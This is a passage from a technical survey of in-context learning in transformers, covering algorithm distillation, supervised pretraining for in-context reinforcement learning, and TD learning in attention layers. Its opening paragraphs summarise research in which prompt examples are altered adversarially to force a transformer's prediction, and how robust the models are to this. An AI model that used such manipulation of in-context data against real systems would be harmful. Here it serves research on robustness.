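In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered examples in the prompt to force a chosen prediction. They proved that changing one example is enough to make a trained linear layer output any number. Gradient descent has the same weakness, so this isn't evidence against the layer performing gradient descent.

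Testing whether an attack on one algorithm also works on another provides more information. Suppose an adversary changes the second target in the prompt $(1,2)$, $(2,4)$ to −51. One gradient step at rate 0.2 then predicts −30 at $x=3$, while least squares predicts −60. An attack designed to make the gradient step predict −30 would also disrupt least squares, but it would not produce the intended prediction.

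Anwar and colleagues applied attacks designed for one gradient step to GPT-2-style transformers. The attacks increased the error but didn't produce the chosen predictions. Attacks designed for least squares brought some transformers' predictions close to those of least squares, but not others, and attacks designed for transformers had quite different effects on least squares than on the transformers. These comparisons don't cover GD++ or a limited number of Newton iterations, which are both better candidates for deep networks than a single gradient step.

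Changing only the targets gives a more general test, because it applies to any method whose predictions are linear in the targets. An adversary can force such a method to give any answer by changing one target, as long as that example influences the prediction for the query. Anwar and colleagues generally had to change several targets to control an eight-layer transformer. Like the results with scaled coefficients, this suggests that the network follows linear regression closely only when the targets are similar in size to those in training.

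Attacks also transferred poorly between large transformers that differed only in their random seed, although those networks did equally well on ordinary prompts. Attacks on networks with three or six layers transferred much better. The large networks may have learned different algorithms, or different approximations to the same algorithm that agree only near the training data. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from their method, because it doesn't examine the networks' internal computations.

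The networks' weakness also depended on their training. When Anwar and colleagues trained them on prompts with three altered examples, the networks became much more robust, even against attacks that altered seven. Neither least squares nor a plain gradient step has this robustness, so the additional training must have changed the learning rule.

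## Algorithm distillation: training a transformer on learning histories

Anwar and colleagues changed a regression transformer's learning rule by changing its training data. Algorithm distillation also relies on training data to shape the learning rule, but it uses records of other agents' training. If a transformer predicts those agents' actions well enough, it should itself improve as it acts in a new task.

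Laskin, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind developed algorithm distillation in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) because earlier transformers that imitated recorded behaviour could not improve by trial and error with their weights fixed. Gato, a DeepMind model that imitates experts on many tasks, needed an expert demonstration to adapt to a new task, and a similar model for Atari games needed changes to its weights. Laskin and colleagues suspected that the training data either showed no learning or came in pieces too short to show it. One earlier Atari model read only 10 to 17 steps at a time, while a game can last thousands.

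### From learning histories to an in-context learner

Algorithm distillation starts by drawing many tasks and training a separate agent on each with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, called the source algorithm. The agents act more or less at random at first and train until they solve their tasks. The experimenter saves all of each agent's observations, actions and rewards, in order, as its learning history.

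A transformer then trains on stretches of these histories that span several episodes. It learns to predict each action by minimizing

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\,o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the agent's action at step $t$ of task $n$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is what it observed just before acting, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is its earlier history. Rewards appear in the history as input, but nothing in the loss tells the transformer to maximize them.

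Finally, the experimenter freezes the weights and lets the transformer act in a new task, starting with an empty context. Its own observations, actions and rewards fill the context, and the oldest drop out when the context is full.

The transformer has to predict improvement because the source agent keeps getting better. Suppose the agent chose the right action 50%, 55%, 60% and 65% of the time in four successive episodes, and will do so 70% of the time in the next. A model that copies the average behaviour in its context predicts 57.5%, for an expected loss of 0.644 per action. Continuing the trend to 70% lowers the loss to 0.611. When a model that continues the trend acts for itself, each slightly better episode enters its context and leads it to predict a better one.

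If the source agent improves ten times more slowly, the transformer gains only about a hundredth as much from predicting that the improvement will continue. Training on short stretches of a slow history therefore does little to make the transformer model learning. Laskin and colleagues trained models with different context lengths and saw the first signs of in-context learning when the context held about one episode, but near-optimal learning required two to four episodes.

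### RL² and training on reward itself

RL², an older approach that Yan Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains a network with a memory over several episodes of the same task. The network keeps its memory from one episode to the next, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward across all the episodes. Exploring in an early episode can therefore raise the total even if that episode earns no reward, because the network can use what it found in later episodes.

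RL² has to interact with the environment throughout training, while algorithm distillation needs only the saved histories. Laskin and colleagues trained RL² for a billion environment steps and used its final performance as an approximate upper bound. They mostly used a long short-term memory network for it because a transformer version was less stable.

The two methods also have different training objectives. RL² can adopt any strategy that earns reward on its training tasks, whereas algorithm distillation imitates the strategy of its source. This may explain their results on a bandit with ten arms and 100 trials. A bandit is a task with a single state in which each action, or arm, gives reward at its own rate. The source algorithm, upper confidence bound (UCB), picks the arm with the highest total of average reward and a bonus that shrinks the more often it tries that arm.

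In training, odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time. Algorithm distillation and RL² both learned new bandits of this kind. Laskin and colleagues then tested them on bandits where even-numbered arms were better 95% of the time. Algorithm distillation still did nearly as well as UCB, but RL² did not. Training rewarded RL² for exploiting the advantage of odd arms, while UCB has no built-in preference for any arm, and a transformer that imitates UCB would have none either. The change was less drastic than it sounds, though, because about 5% of the training cases already favoured even arms.

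### Results in grids and a maze

The other environments hide their goals, so an agent has to find them through reward. In Dark Room, the agent sees only its coordinates and receives a reward for every step it spends on the goal. The hard version has a larger room and gives the reward only once. Key-to-Door rewards the agent for finding an invisible key and then an invisible door. Watermaze shows the agent first-person colour images of a maze with a hidden platform, and patterns on the walls help it remember where the platform is.

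| Environment | What the agent has to find | Learning histories | Final result of algorithm distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | A goal in a 9×9 grid | 2,000 | Matched RL² |
| Dark Room (Hard) | A goal in a 17×17 grid | 2,000 | Matched RL² |
| Key-to-Door | A key and a door in a 9×9 grid | 2,000 | Matched RL² |
| Watermaze | A platform in a 3D maze | 4,000 | Within 13% of RL² |

Key-to-Door has $81^2=6{,}561$ possible tasks, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of them, so most test tasks were new. Models trained on 18 or fewer tasks didn't learn new ones in context. Those trained on 37 to 151 improved somewhat over 300 episodes, and those trained on 1,212 or 2,424 did best.

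To check that long contexts weren't enough by themselves, Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer only on episodes from expert agents. In both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze, its performance stayed flat or got worse. An expert already knows where the goal is, so its episodes never show how to search for it. In Key-to-Door, performance improved slightly because each episode started at a random place, which sometimes put the agent on the key.

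Another Dark Room test filled the context in advance with episodes from source agents at various stages of training, from nearly random to nearly expert. The model trained only on expert data performed about as well as the episodes in its context. The model trained on learning histories improved on every starting policy until it was nearly optimal, and it reached that level faster when the starting policy was better.

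### Why it learned faster than its source

The transformer also needed far fewer steps in a new task than the source algorithm did, partly because of how its training data was recorded. In the grid environments, 100 copies of each source agent acted in parallel and trained a shared policy. After each copy had completed ten episodes, the policy reflected 1,000 episodes of experience, but any one copy's record contained only ten. Laskin and colleagues saved each copy's record separately, so the transformer trained on histories in which improvement appeared a hundred times faster than it was.

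Skipping episodes has a similar effect. Laskin and colleagues ran a single-copy source algorithm for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks, then trained a transformer on every tenth episode of each history. The transformer again learned much faster than its source.

However, the source algorithm starts each task from scratch, while the transformer has already trained on some 2,000 tasks of the same kind. It could have learned, for example, that rewards stay in the same place from one episode to the next. Its speed may therefore come from familiarity with these tasks rather than from a better general learning method. The source algorithms also reached slightly higher final returns, although they trained a separate network for every task.

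### A simpler explanation

Critics have objected that these tasks are too simple and too alike to show that the transformer learned a reinforcement learning algorithm. Dark Room tasks differ only in where the goal is. Once the context contains a reward, it also contains the goal's position, so the transformer could succeed by wandering until it finds a reward and then returning to the same place. It might also have learned to search elsewhere after a failed episode, or to act poorly when its context resembles an agent's early training. None of these behaviors requires general planning or a way to weigh exploration against exploitation.

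The objection also explains why the expert-only model fails. Every expert episode reaches the goal, so the model can't learn from the training data what a missing reward means. It might choose a goal and keep going there, whether or not it finds a reward.

The rule fits both versions of Dark Room. The learning curves rise smoothly, but they are averages over many runs, and an average can rise smoothly even if each run improves in a single jump. For example, if each run has a 10% chance per episode of finding the goal and plays perfectly from then on, the average success rate is 41% after five episodes, 65% after ten and 88% after twenty.

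Key-to-Door requires a longer rule. The agent has to remember two places and visit them in order. It can't see whether it has the key, so it must check whether it has already earned a reward in the current episode. An unseen task usually combines two familiar places, because across 2,000 random tasks the key lies in each cell about 25 times, and so does the door. The rule may still be hard to learn. The model trained on 151 tasks performed poorly, even though that many random tasks would put a key or a door in about 79 of the 81 cells.

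In Watermaze, the agent has to recognize places from images and steer towards them, which makes the rule harder to carry out but no more general. The need for several episodes of context is also consistent with the rule, which works only if the context includes an earlier reward. The transformer's speed is consistent with it too, because an agent following the rule needs to find the goal only once.

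The test with partly trained policies fits less well. A context that already contains a reward should make the agent nearly optimal at once. If the agent instead improves over several episodes, it must also be matching the skill level in its context, which the critics' suggestion about clumsiness allows. Averaging over runs also makes this evidence harder to interpret, because contexts from weak policies may contain no reward, and the agent would first have to search for one.

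The bandit is the hardest case for the rule, because a single reward doesn't identify the best arm when arms give rewards only some of the time. With two arms that give rewards 90% and 50% of the time, an agent that stays after a reward and switches after a failure gets a reward on about 83% of trials, while UCB approaches 90%. To come close to UCB, the transformer presumably had to combine the results of many trials. That is learning from noisy rewards, but a bandit has no sequence of states to plan through.

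Testing transfer to a different task would be more decisive. If a transformer trained only on Dark Room could learn in context to collect keys and unlock boxes, the critics would count that as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer with a fairly general reinforcement learning algorithm. Success at reaching new goal positions in the same room can't provide this evidence.

### Improvement in records without learning

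Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian (2024), in *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning*, applied algorithm distillation to records in which no agent learned. They generated Dark Room episodes with a policy that was given the goal but made wrong moves at a different random rate in each episode. A transformer trained on these episodes in their original order did slightly worse than the policy's average. When they sorted the same episodes from most to least error-prone, a transformer trained on them improved as it played and solved the tasks by the end of the sequence.

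Earlier rewards reveal the goal whichever way the data is ordered, so returning to where they were found should always help predict the policy's moves. But only the sorted data taught the transformer to act more and more reliably. Returning to the reward therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer also learned how skilful to be at each stage. The result also weakens the case for a distilled algorithm, since returns rose even though there was no source algorithm to distil.

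Sorting did not correct for a biased policy. When the policy moved left two-thirds of the time whatever the goal, the transformer copied this bias and failed on goals to the right. Dai and colleagues' method gives less weight to actions that the policy favours and prompts the model to produce an episode better than all previous ones. It handled the biased data and typically learned within tens of episodes.

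Noise distillation produces such orderly records by having an agent that already knows the solution act with a lot of random noise, which fades over successive episodes until its play is nearly perfect. This is much quicker than running a reinforcement learning algorithm on every task, but it requires a working solution to each training task. Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) used this existing technique for tasks with images in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*.

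### Training on the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues) removed the need for ordered records. Its Decision-Pretrained Transformer receives a set of interactions $D$ from a task and a state $s$, and learns to predict the best action in $s$. The interactions can be random, but the experimenter must supply the best action as a label. In a new task, the transformer starts with no interactions, samples actions from its own predictions and adds each finished episode to $D$.

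The labels never show the transformer how to explore, yet exploration follows from its uncertainty. If it fits the training data perfectly, its prediction is

$$P(a\mid s,D)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid D)\,\pi_\tau^*(a\mid s),$$

where $P(\tau\mid D)$ is the probability of task $\tau$ given the interactions and $\pi_\tau^*$ is the best policy for that task. In a bandit, sampling from this prediction amounts to drawing a task that is still plausible and choosing its best arm. This is posterior sampling, a well-studied way to balance exploration and exploitation. As the evidence accumulates, fewer tasks remain plausible and exploration dies away.

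With longer episodes, the equivalence requires a change to the method. If the goal is equally likely to be four steps to the left or four to the right, posterior sampling picks one side and walks there in four steps. A model that samples each move separately may turn back at every step, and takes 16 steps on average to reach either side. Lee and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the model also sees the states and actions so far in the current episode. They left this history out of their experiments, so the model they tested only approximates posterior sampling. The proof also assumes that the recorded actions depended only on what the recorded agent had observed, so it doesn't cover data from experts with private knowledge of the task.

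On five-armed bandits with noisy rewards, the model matched UCB and posterior sampling, even at noise levels absent from its training. These results are better evidence than the Dark Room results that a transformer can learn to weigh uncertain rewards, because no single reward identifies the best arm.

In a 10×10 Dark Room, Lee and colleagues trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. Given random interactions with an average return of 1.1, it achieved 61.5. Algorithm distillation did worse from random data, which they attribute to its being trained to improve on the policy in its context, not necessarily to find the best one. When the interactions included a step onto the goal, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer went straight there. Posterior sampling would do the same, because one reward rules out every other goal. So in Dark Room, the critics'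 simple rule and posterior sampling produce the same behavior once the agent has found the goal.

The best actions may be unavailable for a realistic task, so Lee and colleagues also tried using trained agents' choices as labels. They trained the agents on the 80 tasks with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and took the interactions from the agents' histories. The resulting model did about as well as the one with perfect labels, and better than algorithm distillation. At least in Dark Room, then, ordinary training runs contain enough information to replace perfect labels, and training a model to predict the final policy's actions uses that information better than training it to imitate each stage of learning.

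### Built-in lookup and longer memory

Zisman and colleagues tried to reduce the amount of data required by building an induction head into the transformer, so the model doesn't have to learn one during training. The added lookup layer matches states or whole transitions.

With 100 training tasks in Key-to-Door, their best models were nearly optimal on 100 unseen tasks, while ordinary algorithm distillation failed on the same data. Zisman and colleagues calculate that they needed 7.5 million recorded steps, 27 times fewer than the 204.8 million that Laskin and colleagues generated. Much of this saving comes from using fewer, shorter histories. There were 750 instead of 2,048, a factor of 2.7, and each had 200 episodes instead of 2,000, a factor of ten. The comparison on equal data is therefore better evidence that the lookup layer helps than the saving in steps is.

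Another test indicates that the benefit comes from the lookup itself. In a 3D version of Dark Room, models with the layer scored around 0.7. Models with randomly shuffled matches scored 0.51, no better than the 0.52 of models without the layer. The large gain from looking up past states suggests that these tasks depend heavily on retrieval, as the critics would expect. But models with lookup still need a variety of training goals, because no model generalized from only ten Dark Room goals.

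Algorithm distillation also has trouble with long episodes. The transformer can learn only from what is in its context, and the computation attention requires grows with the square of the context's length. A context that holds a few episodes is enough for the agent to keep track of a goal that never moves, but in a large environment with random outcomes, the agent may need evidence that has dropped out of its context.

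In *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) replaced the transformer with Mamba, a recurrent network whose compute grows linearly with sequence length. They tested it on four simulated robots with 15 to 70 training tasks each, and kept one in every four to ten episodes of the learning histories. Mamba beat a transformer of similar size on all four robots, by a wide margin on two.

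The amount of history the network needed depended on the robot. A simple arm that had to reach a hidden target learned faster with a shorter context. A running robot that had to match a hidden target speed learned effectively only when the context held its entire shortened history, so the two to four episodes that were enough for the grids were not enough for this task. The running robot can't solve its task by returning to a rewarding place, though it could still repeat whichever speed earned the most. Each setting had three training runs, with ten test tasks per run, so the smaller differences between the networks are uncertain.

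### Learning from mediocre data

Many organizations have large records of mediocre decisions but neither complete learning histories nor optimal labels. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, train on such records by giving more weight to the better actions. Their measure is the advantage $A(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ minus the average return from that state under the recorded policy. Each recorded action then counts in the loss with weight

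$$w=e^{A(s,a)/\eta},$$

where $\eta$ controls how strongly the training favours good actions. With $\eta=1$, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with an advantage of −1.

The records may contain too few episodes from each task to estimate the advantage reliably. Dong and colleagues therefore train two more transformers on all the tasks together, one to estimate the return after each action and the other to estimate the average return from each state. They prove that the weighting improves on the recorded policies on average when the advantages are small enough.

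The Dark Room records mixed optimal and random moves so that the average return was below 30% of the optimum. Plain imitation of these records did poorly. On unseen goals, the weighted model started below both algorithm distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer but soon overtook them. It also beat algorithm distillation on two simulated robots. On the harder one, a robot hand that had to reach a target, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer still had a clear advantage because of its optimal labels.

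These results loosen the data requirement but do not remove it. The Dark Room records were poor on average, but they contained good actions because an optimal policy chose some of the moves. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded policies must earn reasonable rewards, and think it highly unlikely that a model could infer near-optimal actions from random behaviour alone. Lee and colleagues' model inferred such actions from random behaviour in Dark Room, but it had learned from optimal labels on the training tasks.

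## What in-context reinforcement learners compute internally

Rising returns show that an agent has learned from its context, but very different procedures can produce the same returns. Researchers have therefore examined the weights and activations of in-context reinforcement learners, as they did with regression networks. The clearest results are for predicting how much reward will follow from each state under a fixed policy, which is a simpler problem than choosing actions.

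### Temporal-difference learning

The value of a state is the expected total of all later rewards, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. One way to estimate it, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait for the rewards and average the totals. Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates its estimate after a single step instead. If $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of state $s$ and $w^\top\phi(s)$ is its estimated value, then a move from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $R$ changes the coefficients by

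$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\big[R+\gamma\,w^\top\phi(s')-w^\top\phi(s)\big]\,\phi(s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The bracket, called the TD error, compares the old estimate with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The update looks like a regression step with $R+\gamma w^\top\phi(s')$ as the target. But this target also depends on $w$, and the update ignores that dependence, so TD learning isn't true gradient descent.

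Suppose that state A leads to state B without a reward, that B leads to the end of the task with a reward of 1, and that $\gamma=0.9$. The true values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. Each state has its own coefficient, which starts at zero, and each round updates both coefficients with $\alpha=0.5$. In the first round, B's estimate rises to 0.5, but A's stays at 0 because its update uses B's initial estimate of zero. In the second round, A's target is $0.9\times0.5=0.45$, so its estimate rises to 0.225. The reward affects the estimates one state further back with each round.

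### An attention layer for each update

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a linear transformer in which every layer performs one such round. Each token describes a transition and contains the features $\phi_j$ of the current state, the discounted features $\gamma\phi'_j$ of the next state, and the reward. The query token contains only the features of the state to evaluate. With the simplest choice of weights, a layer changes the last entry $y_j$ of each token by

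$$y_j\leftarrow y_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\;\phi_i^\top(\gamma\phi'_j-\phi_j).$$

The entry $y_j$ starts as the reward and afterwards equals the TD error under the current coefficients. As in the regression construction, no token contains the coefficients themselves. In the query token the next state's features are zero, so its last entry becomes the estimated value with its sign reversed. With the two transitions above, $1/n$ supplies the learning rate of 0.5:

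| Layers applied | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Last entry, A to B | Last entry, B to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.3375 | 0.125 |

A small change to the attention scores gives the residual gradient method instead, which accounts for the target's dependence on $w$. In the second round it would raise B's estimate only to about 0.55, because it also pulls that estimate down towards A's. A linear transformer can therefore run either method, and we can only find out which one it learns by training it.

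### The weights that training finds

Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer linear transformer to predict values in randomly generated versions of Boyan's chain, a standard small test environment. The layers shared one set of weights, all of them trainable. After 4,000 tasks, the average weights over 30 random seeds closely matched the TD construction, up to a rescaling that does not affect the output. The training objective rewarded only good value estimates, so it did not favour TD learning over the residual gradient as the inner method.

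A single layer would have been much weaker evidence of TD learning, because one TD step from zero coefficients is the same as one regression step with rewards as targets. With the coefficients at zero, the next state's features drop out of the TD error, leaving only the reward. The trained one-layer network did not use the next state's features, while networks with two, three and four layers used them as TD learning requires. Training produced the TD weights only when both the features and the transition probabilities varied across tasks.

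The outer training procedure was itself a form of TD learning, so the network may have inherited its method from that procedure. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) tested this by training 30-layer networks with shared weights on Monte Carlo returns instead. The networks learned the same TD weights, so the inner algorithm doesn't have to match the outer one.

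The proofs cover less than these experiments. Wang, Blaser and colleagues consider one layer and the average training update. They assume that the features are independent of the transitions and rewards, and that reordering the features or flipping their signs leaves their distribution unchanged. Under these assumptions, they identify an invariant set of weights, meaning that training can't leave the set once it has entered. They don't prove that training enters it. The set also contains weights that perform no TD learning, including some that make the layer predict zero for every state.

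Wang, Chandra and Zhang prove that, in deep networks with shared layers, the average training update at the TD weights approaches zero as the number of layers grows. In that limit, the TD weights are a global minimum of a loss that measures the size of the update. Training would therefore stay at these weights if it reached them, but other weights might also bring the loss to zero. The prompt in this theorem lists every state with its expected successor, which an agent exploring a new environment wouldn't know. Given such a prompt, the error shrinks as $\gamma^L$ for $L$ layers. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 30 layers, it is at most about 4% of the largest value.

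*Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the construction to softmax attention. Softmax spreads each update over similar states, which can prevent the estimates from converging to the true values. The convergence proof requires that, for each state, more than a fraction $(1+\gamma)/2$ of the attention weight falls on visits to that same state, which is 95% when $\gamma=0.9$. With ten equally common states, the attention score for a matching state must then exceed the other scores by more than 5.1. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that TD weights are also optimal, in the limit of many steps, for a network that writes out intermediate results.

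### From predicting values to choosing actions

To act better, an agent has to use its value estimates to improve its policy, which value prediction alone does not do. In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) construct linear attention blocks that implement two methods for policy improvement. SARSA applies the TD update to state-action pairs, so the agent can favour the action with the highest estimated value. Actor-critic learning uses the TD error to update both the value estimates and a separate policy.

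Liang and Lai then trained a block to reproduce the teacher algorithm's updates on 5,000 random tasks, each with nine states and four actions. The relevant weights reached a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the constructed weights. On 100 new tasks, the block's returns closely followed the algorithm's, and the SARSA version also found the shortest safe path in an unfamiliar task with a cliff. They prove that training converges to the constructed weights if it starts close enough to them.

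But the block does only part of an agent's work. It takes the current coefficients in its prompt and outputs new ones. An ordinary program turns these into a policy, adds random exploration, collects the next 20 steps and assembles the next prompt. For actor-critic learning, the program also calculates the terms that describe how each action depends on the policy's coefficients. When Liang and Lai replaced these terms with raw features, the block no longer learned the exact policy update. The training target was the update itself, so the experiment can't show whether training on good actions would lead to the same rule.

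Other theory covers complete decision-making algorithms. As Wang, Chandra and Zhang summarize it, *Transformers as Decision Makers*, by Licong Lin, Yu Bai and Song Mei, proves that a model trained to imitate an algorithm's actions comes to behave like that algorithm. It also gives weights that implement three methods: LinUCB, which extends upper confidence bounds to rewards that are linear in known features; Thompson sampling, a form of posterior sampling; and UCB-VI, which combines exploration bonuses with planning over many states. Wang, Chandra and Zhang object that these weights are overly complicated and that there is no evidence that training can find them.

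*Agentic In-Context Learning* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026) proves a broader approximation result. It describes a learner by its state (what it remembers), its update and its decision rule. If these are smooth enough and the number of steps $H$ is fixed, a transformer whose depth grows at most in proportion to $H$ can match the learner's action probabilities as closely as desired. If the probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation after every history, and returns lie between 0 and $B$, the expected returns differ by at most $BH\varepsilon$. With $H=50$, $B=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, they differ by at most 0.05. Because the construction needs more layers as the interaction gets longer, it is unlikely to describe an agent that keeps improving over hundreds of episodes.

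### How one network finds its way to a goal

These constructions don't show what a network trained only to choose good actions will do. *From memories to maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) studied this in a three-layer transformer trained, like the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, to predict the best action from a record of exploration. One version navigated a 5×5 grid and another navigated tree-shaped mazes. Each state appeared as a list of ten random numbers, redrawn for every task, so the network had to work out from the context how the states were connected.

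In the grid, the network acted nearly optimally after a single reward in its context. It took shortcuts in over 60% of tests, often through states it had never encountered. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of every action, did worse on the same data even after repeated passes.

Fang and Rajan looked for signs of two familiar kinds of reinforcement learning. Model-free methods such as Q-learning and TD learning store values, so the researchers trained linear probes to read each state's value from the activations. In the grid, the probes worked well, but better for values based on straight-line distance to the goal than for those based on the number of moves. In the tree mazes, the probes were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, so the values they read could not guide the network from farther away.

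Model-based methods learn how states are connected and plan a route. A network that planned when choosing an action would need information about the states along the route. Fang and Rajan measured how much each remembered transition influenced the chosen action. Transitions near the current state and near the goal had a strong influence, but those in between had little. When they blocked attention from the query to the intermediate states, the network still chose correctly.

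The grid network seems to build a map. Its first layer mainly combines transitions between nearby states. By the second layer, probes can read each state's horizontal and vertical position and the direction to the goal. Blocking the second layer's attention to transitions near the current state or the goal impaired the network's decisions, while the same change in the first or third layer did little harm. The network appears to compare the current state's position with the goal's and move toward the goal. If the goal is three squares to the right and one up, the direction is about 18 degrees above horizontal, so moving right is a good choice. This strategy is close to the one the critics suggested for Dark Room, which was to remember where the reward was and return there, but it also requires a map of unfamiliar states. It works because every grid has the same layout and no walls.

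The tree mazes require a different strategy. In a full tree with 127 states, only the six states on the way from the root to the reward require a left or right turn. The network usually moves back towards the root. Fang and Rajan propose that it also works backwards from the reward, marks the remembered transitions on the path from the root, and then looks for a marked transition involving the current state at each decision. When they restricted the last layer's attention to marked transitions involving the current state, the network's decisions didn't suffer, but they got worse when the layer could attend only to unmarked ones.

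Fang and Rajan conclude that neither strategy is standard model-free learning or model-based planning. This seems right for the grid. Whether it is right for the tree mazes depends on what counts as planning, since joining transitions backwards from a goal is a common way to plan, and the network does this before it receives the query. Fang and Rajan examined the best of five trained networks, so the others may have learned different strategies. Because the network received a fixed record of exploration, the experiment doesn't show how a network chooses what to explore.

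### Distilled agents and the missing tests

In work closer to algorithm distillation, Wu and colleagues trained transformers to imitate an exact Bayesian planner, upper confidence bounds on bandits, and Q-learning, then compared the trained networks with the originals. The networks were far closer to the originals than random transformers were in their actions, updates and returns, and in the states that could be reconstructed from them. Random transformers are a low standard for comparison, though, and the imitation of Q-learning deteriorated more than the other two as interactions became longer.

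In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, networks had to identify a hidden target and could first give up some reward for noisy clues. The networks were compared with four candidate algorithms on histories where the algorithms chose different actions. Networks rewarded for the final answer acted most like the Bayesian planner, while those rewarded for immediate progress acted most like a rule based only on the value of the next clue. Yet probes recovered the probabilities of the possible targets about equally well from both kinds of network. Finding these probabilities inside a network therefore doesn't show how it chooses its actions, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes don't identify a unique internal algorithm.

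Only the TD results here rival the evidence for regression, because the weights match a known algorithm in multilayer networks that could have learned a different method. The main experiments used linear layers with shared weights, but Wang, Blaser and colleagues report that TD learning also emerged with separate weights for each layer and with softmax attention. However, their prompts put a whole transition into each token. An algorithm-distillation transformer receives observations, actions and rewards as a long stream and would first have to join them, as regression networks do through token binding. Fang and Rajan's attention tests provide causal evidence of where a more standard transformer gets its information, but they don't show whether it performs a particular update.

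For agents that improve over many episodes, a stronger test would be to change an internal estimate and check whether later choices follow the proposed algorithm. Suppose a distilled bandit agent has tried arm A 15 times with an average reward of 0.6, and arm B five times with an average of 0.4. A common form of the upper-confidence rule adds a bonus of $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$ to each arm's average, where $t$ is the total number of trials and $n$ is the number for that arm. The scores are about 1.23 for A and 1.49 for B, so an agent following the rule picks B. If an experimenter could find the agent's internal count for B and raise it from 5 to 15, leaving the average unchanged, B's score would fall to about 1.03 and the agent should switch to A. If the agent had only learned to alternate between arms early on and settle down later, the change should not make it switch.

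## Tests of in-context reinforcement learners on unseen tasks and environments

A network that has learned a general reinforcement learning algorithm should be able to learn tasks unlike its training tasks. Papers on in-context reinforcement learning regularly report success on unseen tasks, but an unseen task can be anything from a goal one square away from a familiar one to a game with different rules, controls and images. Dong and colleagues, for example, draw their test tasks from the same distribution as their training tasks, so each test task is new only in being a fresh draw. It helps to separate five kinds of novelty:

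| What is new in the test | Example | What the network can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | Another square in the same room | The room, the moves and the way to nearby squares |
| The combination of known parts | A familiar key position with a familiar door position | Each part separately |
| The dynamics or the body | A heavier car | The purpose of the task and a cautious style of control |
| The set of actions | Several extra moves | The environment and what earns reward |
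| The family of environments | A platform game after training on mazes | Only general habits, such as repeating what worked |

The order is rough because the size of a change also matters. A goal far from all the familiar ones can cause more trouble than a slightly heavier car. Moeini and colleagues therefore compare results one benchmark at a time in their survey.

### New goals and new combinations

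An unseen task in Dark Room can require little beyond what a network learned in training. Lee and colleagues used a 10×10 version, training on 80 goals and testing on the other 20. If such a split is random, only about one test goal in 250 has no training goal directly beside it. A network that can reach every training goal can therefore get within one step of almost every test goal.

In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use a chessboard to show why unseen goals can be an easy test. If all the training goals are on black squares, every white square is unseen, but an agent can reach one by interpolating between the policies it learned for the black squares. In their harder test, the agent starts at the centre and the goals tend to be farther away than in training. A square at distance $d$ from the centre receives a goal with probability proportional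 to $e^{-\alpha d}$ in training and $e^{\alpha d}$ in testing.

With $\alpha=0.5$ in a 9×9 room, for example, the outermost ring of squares would contain about 18% of the goals in training and 62% in testing, so a network would still have met many goals at the edge in training. The two distributions stop overlapping only in the limit of large $\alpha$, the case the paper's theorem covers. The agent in these experiments, SCARED, did earn more reward in later episodes than in earlier ones.

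In Key-to-Door, an unseen task is usually a new combination of a key location and a door location that each appeared in training. According to Moeini and colleagues' survey, AMAGO, a transformer agent that Jake Grigsby and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, adapted to a new Key-to-Door environment in only 300 interactions. This is fast, but the network had already been trained on tasks of the same kind.

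DeepMind's Adaptive Agent has to combine many more task parts. Jakob Bauer and colleagues trained it in XLand 2.0, a 3D world that generates tasks with different goals, rules and layouts, and prioritized tasks slightly beyond its ability. It then learned new tasks by trial and error with its weights fixed. *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* (Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) notes that the agent trained on billions of tasks, and classifies its results as generalization to new rewards, states and dynamics. That seems fair for the individual tasks, but the training and test tasks came from the same generator, so the agent may have seen most parts of the test tasks before.

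### New dynamics and bodies

Changing an agent's body or the physics of its environment changes what its actions do. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents handle such changes in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, size, type of drive and other properties were, then trained agents on the most ordinary 80% and tested them on the rest.

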